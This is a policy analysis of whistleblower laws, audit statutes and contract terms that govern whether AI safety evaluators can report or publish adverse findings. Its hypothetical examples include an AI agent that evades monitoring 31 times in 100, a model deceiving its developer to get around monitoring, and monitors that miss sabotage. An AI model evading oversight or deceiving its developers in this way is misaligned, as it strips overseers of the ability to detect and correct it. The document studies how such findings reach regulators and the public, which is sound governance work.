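The U.S. Code protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also use the secret in court if the filing is under seal, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*.

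The immunity covers any individual, so it protects a doctoral student, a contractor or an unpaid outside evaluator as well as an employee. It may not protect their university or nonprofit, which a company could still try to sue.

The harder condition for a safety finding to meet is that the disclosure must concern a suspected violation of law. Suppose an evaluator working inside a large developer learns from its records that the company skipped a test promised in its published safety policy. She also finds in her tests that the company's newest agent evades monitoring 31 times in 100. California requires the largest developers to follow their published policies, so she could report the skipped test to the state's attorney general and include the records that prove it.

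The evasion rate is not itself a legal violation. She could report it under the immunity only if it pointed to one, such as the company misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, which California also forbids. State AI laws widen the federal immunity because each new duty they place on developers creates another kind of violation that insiders can lawfully report.

The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so a company could still claim that the evaluator broke her contract. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to hide lawbreaking from officials, but she would have to defend the case to find out. The immunity also does not excuse illegal access, so she could be liable if she found the records by opening files that her permissions did not cover.

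Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs the use of confidential information. A company that leaves out the notice cannot collect extra damages or attorney fees from that person in a federal trade secret case. An evaluator who works without pay under an access agreement may not count as a contractor, so she might have the immunity without being told about it.

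Publishing is riskier than reporting, although a criminal case seems unlikely. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, which would be difficult to prove against a researcher who published a failure rate to warn users. A civil lawsuit is more likely, and Betty Dong withdrew her thyroid paper over the prospect of one.

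### Protection for AI companies' employees

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving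 a weapon of mass destruction, serious autonomous misconduct or a loss of control. Unlike the trade secret immunity, this protection can cover reports of dangerous activities that break no law.

California's AI whistleblower law covers few people. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. This excludes an engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk, as well as professors and evaluators from other organisations. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this narrowness and the lack of compensatory and punitive damages.

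The remedies still give employees some protection. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief and keep it in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to order it, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

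The list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators, so the act would not protect a message to METR, even one about a catastrophic risk. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over messages to METR. Companies that bring in evaluators could promise staff the same protection when they talk to an evaluator.

California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects other employees. It bars employers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of law to the government or to a superior, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). LaborLawCenter's *CA Whistleblowers Protection* notes that the law covers employees of the University of California. The university therefore could not lawfully punish a professor for reporting a sponsor's lawbreaking. But the sponsor is not her employer, so the law would probably not stop it from ending her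 grant or closing her account.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's rules. Its whistleblower section uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive reports.

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Main limit |
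|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity | Any individual | Officials and attorneys in confidence, and courts under seal | Only suspected violations of law |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees, including University of California staff | Government bodies, managers and colleagues who can investigate | Binds the employer, not a sponsor |
| California SB 53 | Developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Catastrophic risks or violations of the act |
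| Illinois act, from 2027 | The same group | The same, plus the state emergency agency | The same |

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If one of CAISI's testing agreements barred company staff from discussing a test with state officials, the company could argue that the agreement overrides SB 53.

### What happens after the report

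None of the four laws in the table protects a person who publishes. There is a reasonable case for this limit. An official can examine a working attack or a trade secret without spreading it, and an employee who suspects a danger may be wrong. If insiders could lawfully publish whatever alarmed them, companies would probably share less with their own safety staff and with evaluators.

A law that protects reports to regulators but not warnings to the public can leave customers unaware of a risk. Such a law would have helped Nancy Olivieri report a drug's dangers, but not warn her patients. AI users are in a similar position to those patients, since they can stop relying on a faulty product only if somebody tells them about the fault.

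Customers might not learn from officials what employees have reported. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, as federal law allows for some results of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The attorney general and the state's emergency office may pass reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but must strongly consider trade secrets in doing so. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised, combined summary of employees' reports each year. A customer who read it might learn that several employees had reported dangers, but not which companies they worked for.

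Outside researchers can also report to officials, because both states must let any member of the public report a "critical safety incident". California's officials must review reports from developers but are not required to review those from the public. Neither act protects an outside researcher who breaks a confidentiality promise by making such a report.

The definition of an incident also leaves out most research findings. It includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The 31 evasions in 100 attempts would not count, because the evaluator was testing for them. METR's discovery that Anthropic's monitoring missed some AI agents would probably not count either, since it concerned a weakness, not an incident that had caused harm. The exclusion keeps routine test results from overwhelming the reporting system,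 but such results are also the best early warning researchers can offer.

### Illinois: the auditor writes and the company redacts

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, and note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of these companies. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

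The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents the company redacted for the public. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company may restrict note-taking, require the auditor to work on its premises and require confidentiality.

An auditor could find, for example, that a developer had promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons but had skipped the test for two models out of five. The act requires the auditor to describe and explain material deviations like this and recommend improvements. If the auditor delivers the report on 1 June 2028, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy by 1 July.

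The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, so the company should have to publish the finding about the skipped tests. It might claim that the number of models is a trade secret, but it would have to describe and justify that redaction as far as those same concerns allowed. Liam Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for a similar explanation of each redaction in METR's report, but no law obliged Anthropic to give one.

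These terms protect adverse results much better than an ordinary contract that lets the company redact "any non-public information", but the company still makes the first decision on each redaction. The auditor has no stated right to publish, to object publicly to a cut, or to say whether the missing passages change the conclusions. Under the act, the emergency agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the company may still apply its redactions. But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to get full copies some other way.

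The best check on redactions may be the next year's audit, which covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rules. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, so an auditor in 2029 could report that the company had cut too much from the 2028 report. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so a court could examine it too. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

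A good audit result is limited evidence of safety, because the auditor checks whether the company did what the act and its own published policy require. A developer that promises few tests can pass easily, and the audit may never cover a dangerous behaviour that no policy mentions. A company could also avoid the audit altogether by building a capable model that stays below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

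SB 53 has no audit requirement, but it already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company writes the summary, under the same redaction rules as in Illinois. The company could reduce a long, critical evaluation to one sentence, as long as that sentence was not materially false or misleading.

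### California's verification bodies

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The act does not require any developer to hire one.

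These organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, their governance and any changes in funding that affect their independence. The act does not require them to report what they found, so a verifier could find serious faults in a product and comply without naming it.

Under the act, the fact that a company was audited under a recognised standard is also relevant in a lawsuit, though not conclusive. A company could therefore benefit in court from commissioning an audit without publishing the results, although the person suing might demand to see them.

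The agency could still help protect publication when it writes the criteria. It must consider whether a verifier is free from the assessed company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations", including through contractual safeguards. It could reasonably decide that a verifier fails that test if its client can veto its report. But the act does not require this, and the quoted words are about reaching conclusions, which a verifier might do freely even if its report is never published.

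Other states are also still experimenting. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot for up to five verification bodies and a Virginia study of whether such bodies would be useful. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company, to the body that oversees verifiers and, when a problem needs correcting, to the relevant regulator. The public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. Regulators would then see more than they do in Illinois, but the public might see less, because Illinois requires publication of the report itself.

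### European duties to evaluate and to publish

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's appendix on evaluation requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). This requirement does not itself give those evaluators a right to publish.

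The code also asks signatories to include available reports from these evaluators in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office. They should do so only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The public receives a summary of the model report when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

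The reference to existing confidentiality duties matters most when a result is adverse. If an access agreement lets a developer redact or veto a report, the code does not cancel that term. An evaluator negotiating a new agreement could still cite the code, since a developer that has signed the code would look inconsistent demanding the final say over publication.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. To qualify, researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time after the research ends. This duty is subject to users' rights and data protection law, but has no exception for results unfavorable to the platform.

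Kalkar and colleagues note that the platform may ask the regulator to amend a request for data and may propose alternative data, while the researchers must show that the access they want is necessary and proportionate. The platform therefore objects before anyone knows what the study will find, whereas a company in Horizon Europe can object after it has learned about the results. A platform that fears a particular finding could still offer less revealing data at the start, but a regulator would decide whether the substitute was good enough.

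Article 40 would be a useful model for research on AI products, but it does not cover most of the evidence that AI evaluators need, because a developer's unreleased models and internal monitoring records are not platform data. A company that runs both a large platform and an AI laboratory could be required to give researchers access to the platform's data but not to the laboratory's.

### Bills before Congress

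Congress had not enacted any of the main federal proposals by October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues listed their status. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, would require two audits a year by CAISI-licensed verifiers.

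The discussion draft would give verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Depending on the final wording, this could protect an evaluator whom a company sued over a critical report, which none of the state laws would do. The draft would also override some state AI laws, possibly including the Illinois audit requirement, in which case the public could lose its right to read the audit.

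Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress adopted that threshold, customers and other scientists would have to respond to any less extreme finding without the government, and could do so only if the evaluator were free to publish it. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

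## Contract terms that protect the disclosure of AI failures

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials, so a researcher who wants to tell the public about a safety finding has to rely on her contract. The best time to negotiate is before the tests begin, because neither side yet knows whether the results will embarrass the company. Each protective term blocks one way a finding could be kept from the public. Each also requires the company to give something up, which helps explain why companies accept some terms more readily than others.

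Four proposals from 2026 cover most of these terms. In January, Miles Brundage and colleagues described a system of independent audits of companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton. That month, Charnock and colleagues made recommendations for evaluators who work inside companies. In November, Kalkar and colleagues proposed rules for verification bodies that would answer to a separate overseer.

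### Limits on what the company can remove

The UK government's Agreement 4A allows a finding about a product's characteristics to become the company's confidential information. A contract can prevent this by limiting proprietary information to what the company supplied and marked as confidential, and by stating that measurements of a model's behaviour are not proprietary.

However, publishing some measurements would reveal a company's strengths. If evaluators report that an unreleased model completes 80% of a set of hard programming tasks, a rival learns how far behind it is. The contract could exclude only failures from the definition of confidential information, but the two sides would then argue about what counts as a failure. The ability to find security flaws, for example, is useful to some customers but dangerous if misused. It would be simpler to let the company hold back results about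 an unreleased model until its release, with a final date in case the model is never released.

Embedded evaluators will still see other secrets, so the company needs some right to redact. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow a redaction only where something important is at stake for security, public safety, people's privacy, the company's intellectual property or sensitive data about its customers, and would put a time limit on the process. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar list from Dario Amodei, which covers security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive material, and other parties' confidential information.

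The two lists differ most on commercial sensitivity. A company could cite commercial sensitivity to redact a high failure rate, but would struggle to call the rate intellectual property. Amodei's ban on redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable helps only if someone other than the company decides whether that was the reason for a redaction. Both lists protect findings better than they protect evidence. Anthropic could probably have justified most of its November redactions under either list, because information that helps rivals speed up their research is valuable intellectual property.

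A closed list of secrets carries some risk for a company, because it cannot foresee them all. For example, an embedded evaluator might overhear merger plans, which the forum's list does not obviously cover. But such information rarely belongs in a safety report, so the risk seems small.

Giving up the approval right is a bigger concession. The approval clause that Betty Dong signed delayed her thyroid paper by 27 months, but a company without such a clause risks seeing an evaluator publish a mistake. Brundage and colleagues would reduce that risk by letting the company correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and answer preliminary conclusions at set points before the report is final. The auditors would document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so readers could see how the auditors dealt with its objections.

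### Deadlines and an arbiter

If a contract lets researchers publish when the company has not replied within a fixed review period, the company cannot block a paper by never replying. The company has to keep someone available to read drafts, and if that person misses an email, the paper could reveal a trade secret. A named contact and a reminder two days before the deadline would remove most of that risk.

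The length of the review period matters more when reports are frequent. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. With a 30-day review each time, the company would be reviewing drafts for 120 days a year, and all the evidence in each report would be at least a month old when published. METR gave the companies in its pilot one week. Two weeks would probably be enough for a report of moderate length, since the company's staff will already have worked alongside the evaluators.

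Horizon Europe's rules set a deadline for objections but do not say how to settle them. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an impartial arbitration authority whose decisions are final and legally binding. Technical disputes over a finding would go to a panel of verifiers who took no part in the original work, and any remaining disagreement would be shown in the assessment record. Brundage and colleagues would use arbitration for disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body can take over, and they do not want these disputes to delay the audit significantly.

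A contract has to set the arbiter's deadline in days and specify what happens if the arbiter misses it. If publication then goes ahead by default, the company has a reason to object early and only to what matters, whereas if the paper has to wait, the company can delay it for weeks by objecting to everything.

An arbiter has to read the disputed passage, so another person learns the secret. A wrong decision to publish is also permanent, whereas an arbiter can reverse a wrong redaction later. Companies can fairly cite this difference as a reason to keep the final decision for themselves. The argument is less convincing once the product is on sale, because a late warning cannot undo harm done to users in the meantime.

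### Telling readers what is missing

A materiality statement prevents a company from quietly removing the evidence behind a conclusion. It places little burden on the company, although readers may assume the worst when an evaluator says that a missing passage matters. A harder problem is that the evaluator is judging its own report. Brundage and colleagues think that another auditor with the unredacted version should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. If the contract allowed this, the other auditor could also check the materiality statement, but the company would have to show its secrets to one more organisation.

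Evaluators also need the right to announce that a company ended or restricted their work. METR's pilot let companies withdraw without the public knowing. The AI Evaluator Forum links to the pilot's report as an early use of AEF-1, its standard and checklist for independent evaluations, so adopting the standard evidently did not rule out undisclosed withdrawals. AEF-1 dates from 4 December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum.

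The proposals differ on what readers should conclude when a company refuses to provide records. Suppose a company provides ten of twelve months of monitoring logs and refuses to provide the rest. Kalkar and colleagues would have the verifier report that it could not assess the two missing months. They would accept a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid result, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. The auditor could then count the two missing months against the company.

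An adverse inference puts more pressure on the company but is more likely to be unfair, since the company may have lost the logs or promised a customer to keep them private. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal, and a contract could let the evaluator publish that reason.

If the company ends the project, the researchers need to keep their data. James Kahn's team published its HIV trial without the final follow-up data, which the sponsor had withheld. Developers also have real security concerns, and Charnock and colleagues list restrictions on taking copies off site among the reasonable security measures. They also mention escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the evaluators' notes. Escrow would suit both sides fairly well, because the evaluators would not take secrets off site and the company could not get rid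 of the evidence by cancelling the agreement. The stored copy could still be hacked or obtained by court order, so the company might ask the third party to delete it after a year or two.

Evaluators also have material to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluation's inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. Otherwise a company could train its next model on the same test, and a lower failure rate the following year would be weak evidence that the model was safer.

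Publishing the contract would prevent the problem seen in the older Danish drug trials, where none of the articles mentioned the sponsors' powers. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. They accept that a company may need to keep the scope of an audit private, but think outsiders need to know who carried it out, when, why and how. Once the terms are public, later evaluators can ask for the best ones the company has granted. The company may dislike that, but standard terms would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

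### Where the proposals disagree

The exit clause shows most clearly how far each proposal would go to win companies' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues think that a clause hiding the findings, but not the fact that an assessment took place, might persuade reluctant companies to take part. However, they leave it out of their final recommendations and call for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. The AI Evaluator Forum allows only redaction as a limit on the release of findings, which rules out an exit clause. Kalkar and colleagues would not let companies suppress material findings either.

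Suppose ten companies accept assessments with an exit clause and three use it to withhold their reports. The public gets seven reports, probably the more favourable ones, and three notices that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a notice could create a false sense of security if people take participation as evidence of good practice. Better-informed readers would probably assume that the three withheld reports were bad. The more readers assume this, the less the clause helps companies, and the weaker the argument that it encourages participation.

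The proposals differ more on how much the public should see. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They would give the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and let the company publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Kalkar and colleagues would also give the public only a short statement of the result. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to release their findings and evidence, subject to the listed redactions.

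A fair summary can still leave out a great deal. Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed reports partly because evaluators may be pressed to omit findings such as a near miss that revealed an important weakness but caused no harm. A hospital choosing a chatbot, though, might find a one-page statement with the failure rate more useful than a long technical report. But other scientists cannot check the figure in such a statement, and neither proposal for a short public document guarantees that the figure will be included.

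| Proposal | What the company can do to the report | Who settles disputes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, January | Correct errors and respond; it may write the public summary | An arbitrator or, later, a standard-setting body | A summary that the auditor attests is fair, or a redacted report |
| AI Evaluator Forum, September | Redact on listed grounds, within a time limit | The letter names nobody | Findings, evidence, methods and terms |
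| Charnock and colleagues, September | Redact narrowly defined sensitive information | Evaluators keep editorial control and can publish unresolved disagreements | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Kalkar and colleagues, November | Take corrective action and raise reasoned disputes | A binding arbiter on access, an expert panel on findings | A structured statement of scope, result and limitations |

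The disagreement comes partly from the setting. Charnock and colleagues and the forum are writing about evaluators whom companies invite, where a published report may be the only outside pressure. Kalkar and colleagues assume that an oversight body reads the full record. Without that body, their short public statement would protect readers much less.

Another approach is to agree in advance what the evaluators will test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around testing a developer's safety claims and reporting the results publicly. A company that has announced that its monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts can hardly argue that a measured rate of 70% is a trade secret. But a developer could make few or vague claims, and an evaluator might find something serious that no claim covers, so a contract would also need to protect the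 disclosure of unexpected findings.

### Security holds and coordinated disclosure

The best reason to delay publishing a safety finding is to protect people from attack. Researchers can usually describe a chatbot flaw safely once the developer has repaired it, so the contract should set an end date for any delay over an unpatched flaw. Instructions for producing a pathogen remain dangerous even after a repair, so the contract should let researchers leave such details out permanently while still publishing the failure rate.

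Software security has a well-tested practice for limiting publication delays, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, waits for a set period and then publishes whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days from the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act quickly and helps researchers who keep to it defend themselves against charges of recklessness.

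The 30 extra days make little sense for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because one repair reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot repair copies that people already have, so waiting until every user is safe would delay publication indefinitely.

A publication hold that lasts "until fixed" is risky because AI safeguards rarely become perfect. A developer may cut a failure rate from 30% to 5% and reasonably call the flaw fixed, or say that it is still working on the rest. Retraining a model can take longer than 45 days. A set publication date avoids this dispute, although an arbiter might extend it once if the developer showed that a repair was close and that publication would help attackers.

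One flaw may also affect several developers' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Under an ordinary contract, a researcher who found the same weakness in a sponsor's model and four competitors' models might not be allowed to warn the competitors. The contract should permit that warning. It should also set a single publication date so that the slowest of the five companies cannot delay public disclosure.

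The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. Reports should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, let other evaluators replicate it. UK AISI describes the Canadian approach as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as data on chemical or biological hazards and insights into how to defeat safeguards.

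The two reasons for withholding this material are to prevent misuse and to avoid data contamination, which happens when test questions leak into later models' training data and make the test useless. Withholding it makes replication harder, so evaluators would need a way to share it privately with other qualified teams.

A company could still label an embarrassing result a security problem. To prevent this, the contract can require the company to identify the passage that would help an attacker and explain how. A failure rate alone will seldom meet that test. But news that a safeguard often fails may prompt attackers to look for the weakness before the developer has repaired it. In those cases, researchers can withhold the rate until the hold ends.

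### Legal safe harbour and the fear of losing access

A researcher with the right to publish may still keep quiet if she thinks the company will sue. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), together with a technical safe harbour that would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Their proposal mainly concerns outsiders who test public products. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop also called for safe harbours, according to the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The speakers pointed out that software security researchers already had reporting systems and legal protections that AI researchers lacked.

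Charnock and colleagues would write the promise into the evaluator's agreement. The agreement would specify which activities the promise covers and when the protection ends, preserve any whistleblowing rights, and set out what happens if a court orders the evaluator to hand over documents. The company would give up some claims against an evaluator who stays within the agreed scope but causes damage, for example by crashing a live system. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the protection conditional on following established good practice and warns against a gap in which nobody is liable.

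A safe harbour would have helped Nancy Olivieri when Apotex threatened her with legal action over a trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause, but it would not have stopped the company from ending the trial. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for broader protection from retaliation, including funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still be funded if their conclusions are unflattering.

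Even these terms cannot remove an evaluator's hope of future access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard does not address this. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator is assessing his sister's AI company when it offers him a job at four times his salary. The evaluator worries that he will lose both the job and later invitations unless his report is glowing. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

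Cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a company would address the conflict of interest created by a possible job offer. Charnock and colleagues recommend managing conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, because few people have the necessary skills and a blanket ban on past ties would exclude too many of them. An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to regulate, since a company can always find an innocent reason not to invite them.

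Longer agreements would help a little. If a contract guarantees four quarterly assessments and lets the company cancel only for a serious security breach, the evaluators can publish a critical report in the first quarter and still have access for three more. The pressure to avoid criticism returns as the renewal date approaches. A company would also be stuck for a year with an evaluator who proved incompetent, unless the arbiter could end the agreement on that ground.

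### One finding under four agreements

Suppose a government programme and an AI company jointly fund a university team to test the company's new office assistant. A safeguard is supposed to stop the assistant from showing one customer's files to another. On 1 March the team finds that the safeguard fails in 31 of 100 trials, and it tells the company that day. It sends the company a draft report on 8 March. The product goes on sale on 15 April, 45 days after the finding.

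With 100 trials, the true failure rate under these conditions probably lies between 23% and 41%. The company can fairly ask the team to publish that range, but it cannot reasonably claim that the safeguard works.

Under an ordinary university contract with a 30-day review, the company has until 7 April to object. It can remove its own documents and probably the name of the unreleased product. The team can then publish the failure rate, eight days before the release, and add the name once the product is public. If the contract allows 90 days, the company can delay the report until 6 June, and customers could use the product for 52 days without knowing about the failure.

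If the team did the same work for NIST's AI consortium under the 2023 template, the review for proprietary information would also end on 7 April. The team would then have to wait for NIST to publish the collective results, which it has no deadline to do. The company could repair the safeguard in the meantime, but its customers would have no way of knowing to ask whether it had.

An access agreement with an open-ended redaction right could leave even less information for readers. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. If the office assistant's developer had this right and used all of it, readers would learn that a team had tested the product, but nothing about the result. OpenAI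 did not redact that much, and the published report explains its methods, evidence and limitations and how much the redactions matter. The university team, however, would have to rely on its sponsor to show similar restraint.

Under the protective terms, the company has two weeks to object, until 22 March. Suppose it objects to a description of how the safeguard is built, the details of how the files leaked and the figure of 31 in 100. The team cuts the description as intellectual property and agrees to withhold the leak details for security, but refuses to cut the figure. The arbiter has seven days to decide and rules on 29 March that the figure stays, because a measurement of the product's behaviour is not proprietary.

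The security hold runs for 45 days from the first report, so it ends on 15 April, the day of the release. The wait does not harm customers because they cannot use the product before then. During the hold, the team can take the finding to the company's board, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, while the directors still have time to postpone the release. If the company repairs the safeguard and a second test produces 4 failures in 100, the report can include both results. If the company does nothing, the team still publishes the report with the original figure but leaves out the details of the leak.

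| Agreement | Date the public can learn the failure rate | What a customer knows on 15 April | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University contract, 30-day review | 7 April | The failure rate | Its own confidential documents |
| University contract, 90-day review | 6 June | Nothing | Its own confidential documents |
| NIST consortium template | No fixed date | Nothing | Its proprietary information |
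| Access agreement with open-ended redaction | Possibly never | Perhaps only that a test took place, and on what terms | Any non-public information, including the result |
| Protective terms | 15 April | The failure rate, any retest and the contract's terms | The safeguard's design and the details of the leak |

A good university contract protects disclosure almost as well as the full set of terms, and it lets the team publish the number a week earlier. This advantage holds only if the team needs nothing from the company except money and the product. If the team also signs the access agreement to get the assistant before its release, the university can publish on 7 April only what the company has not redacted.
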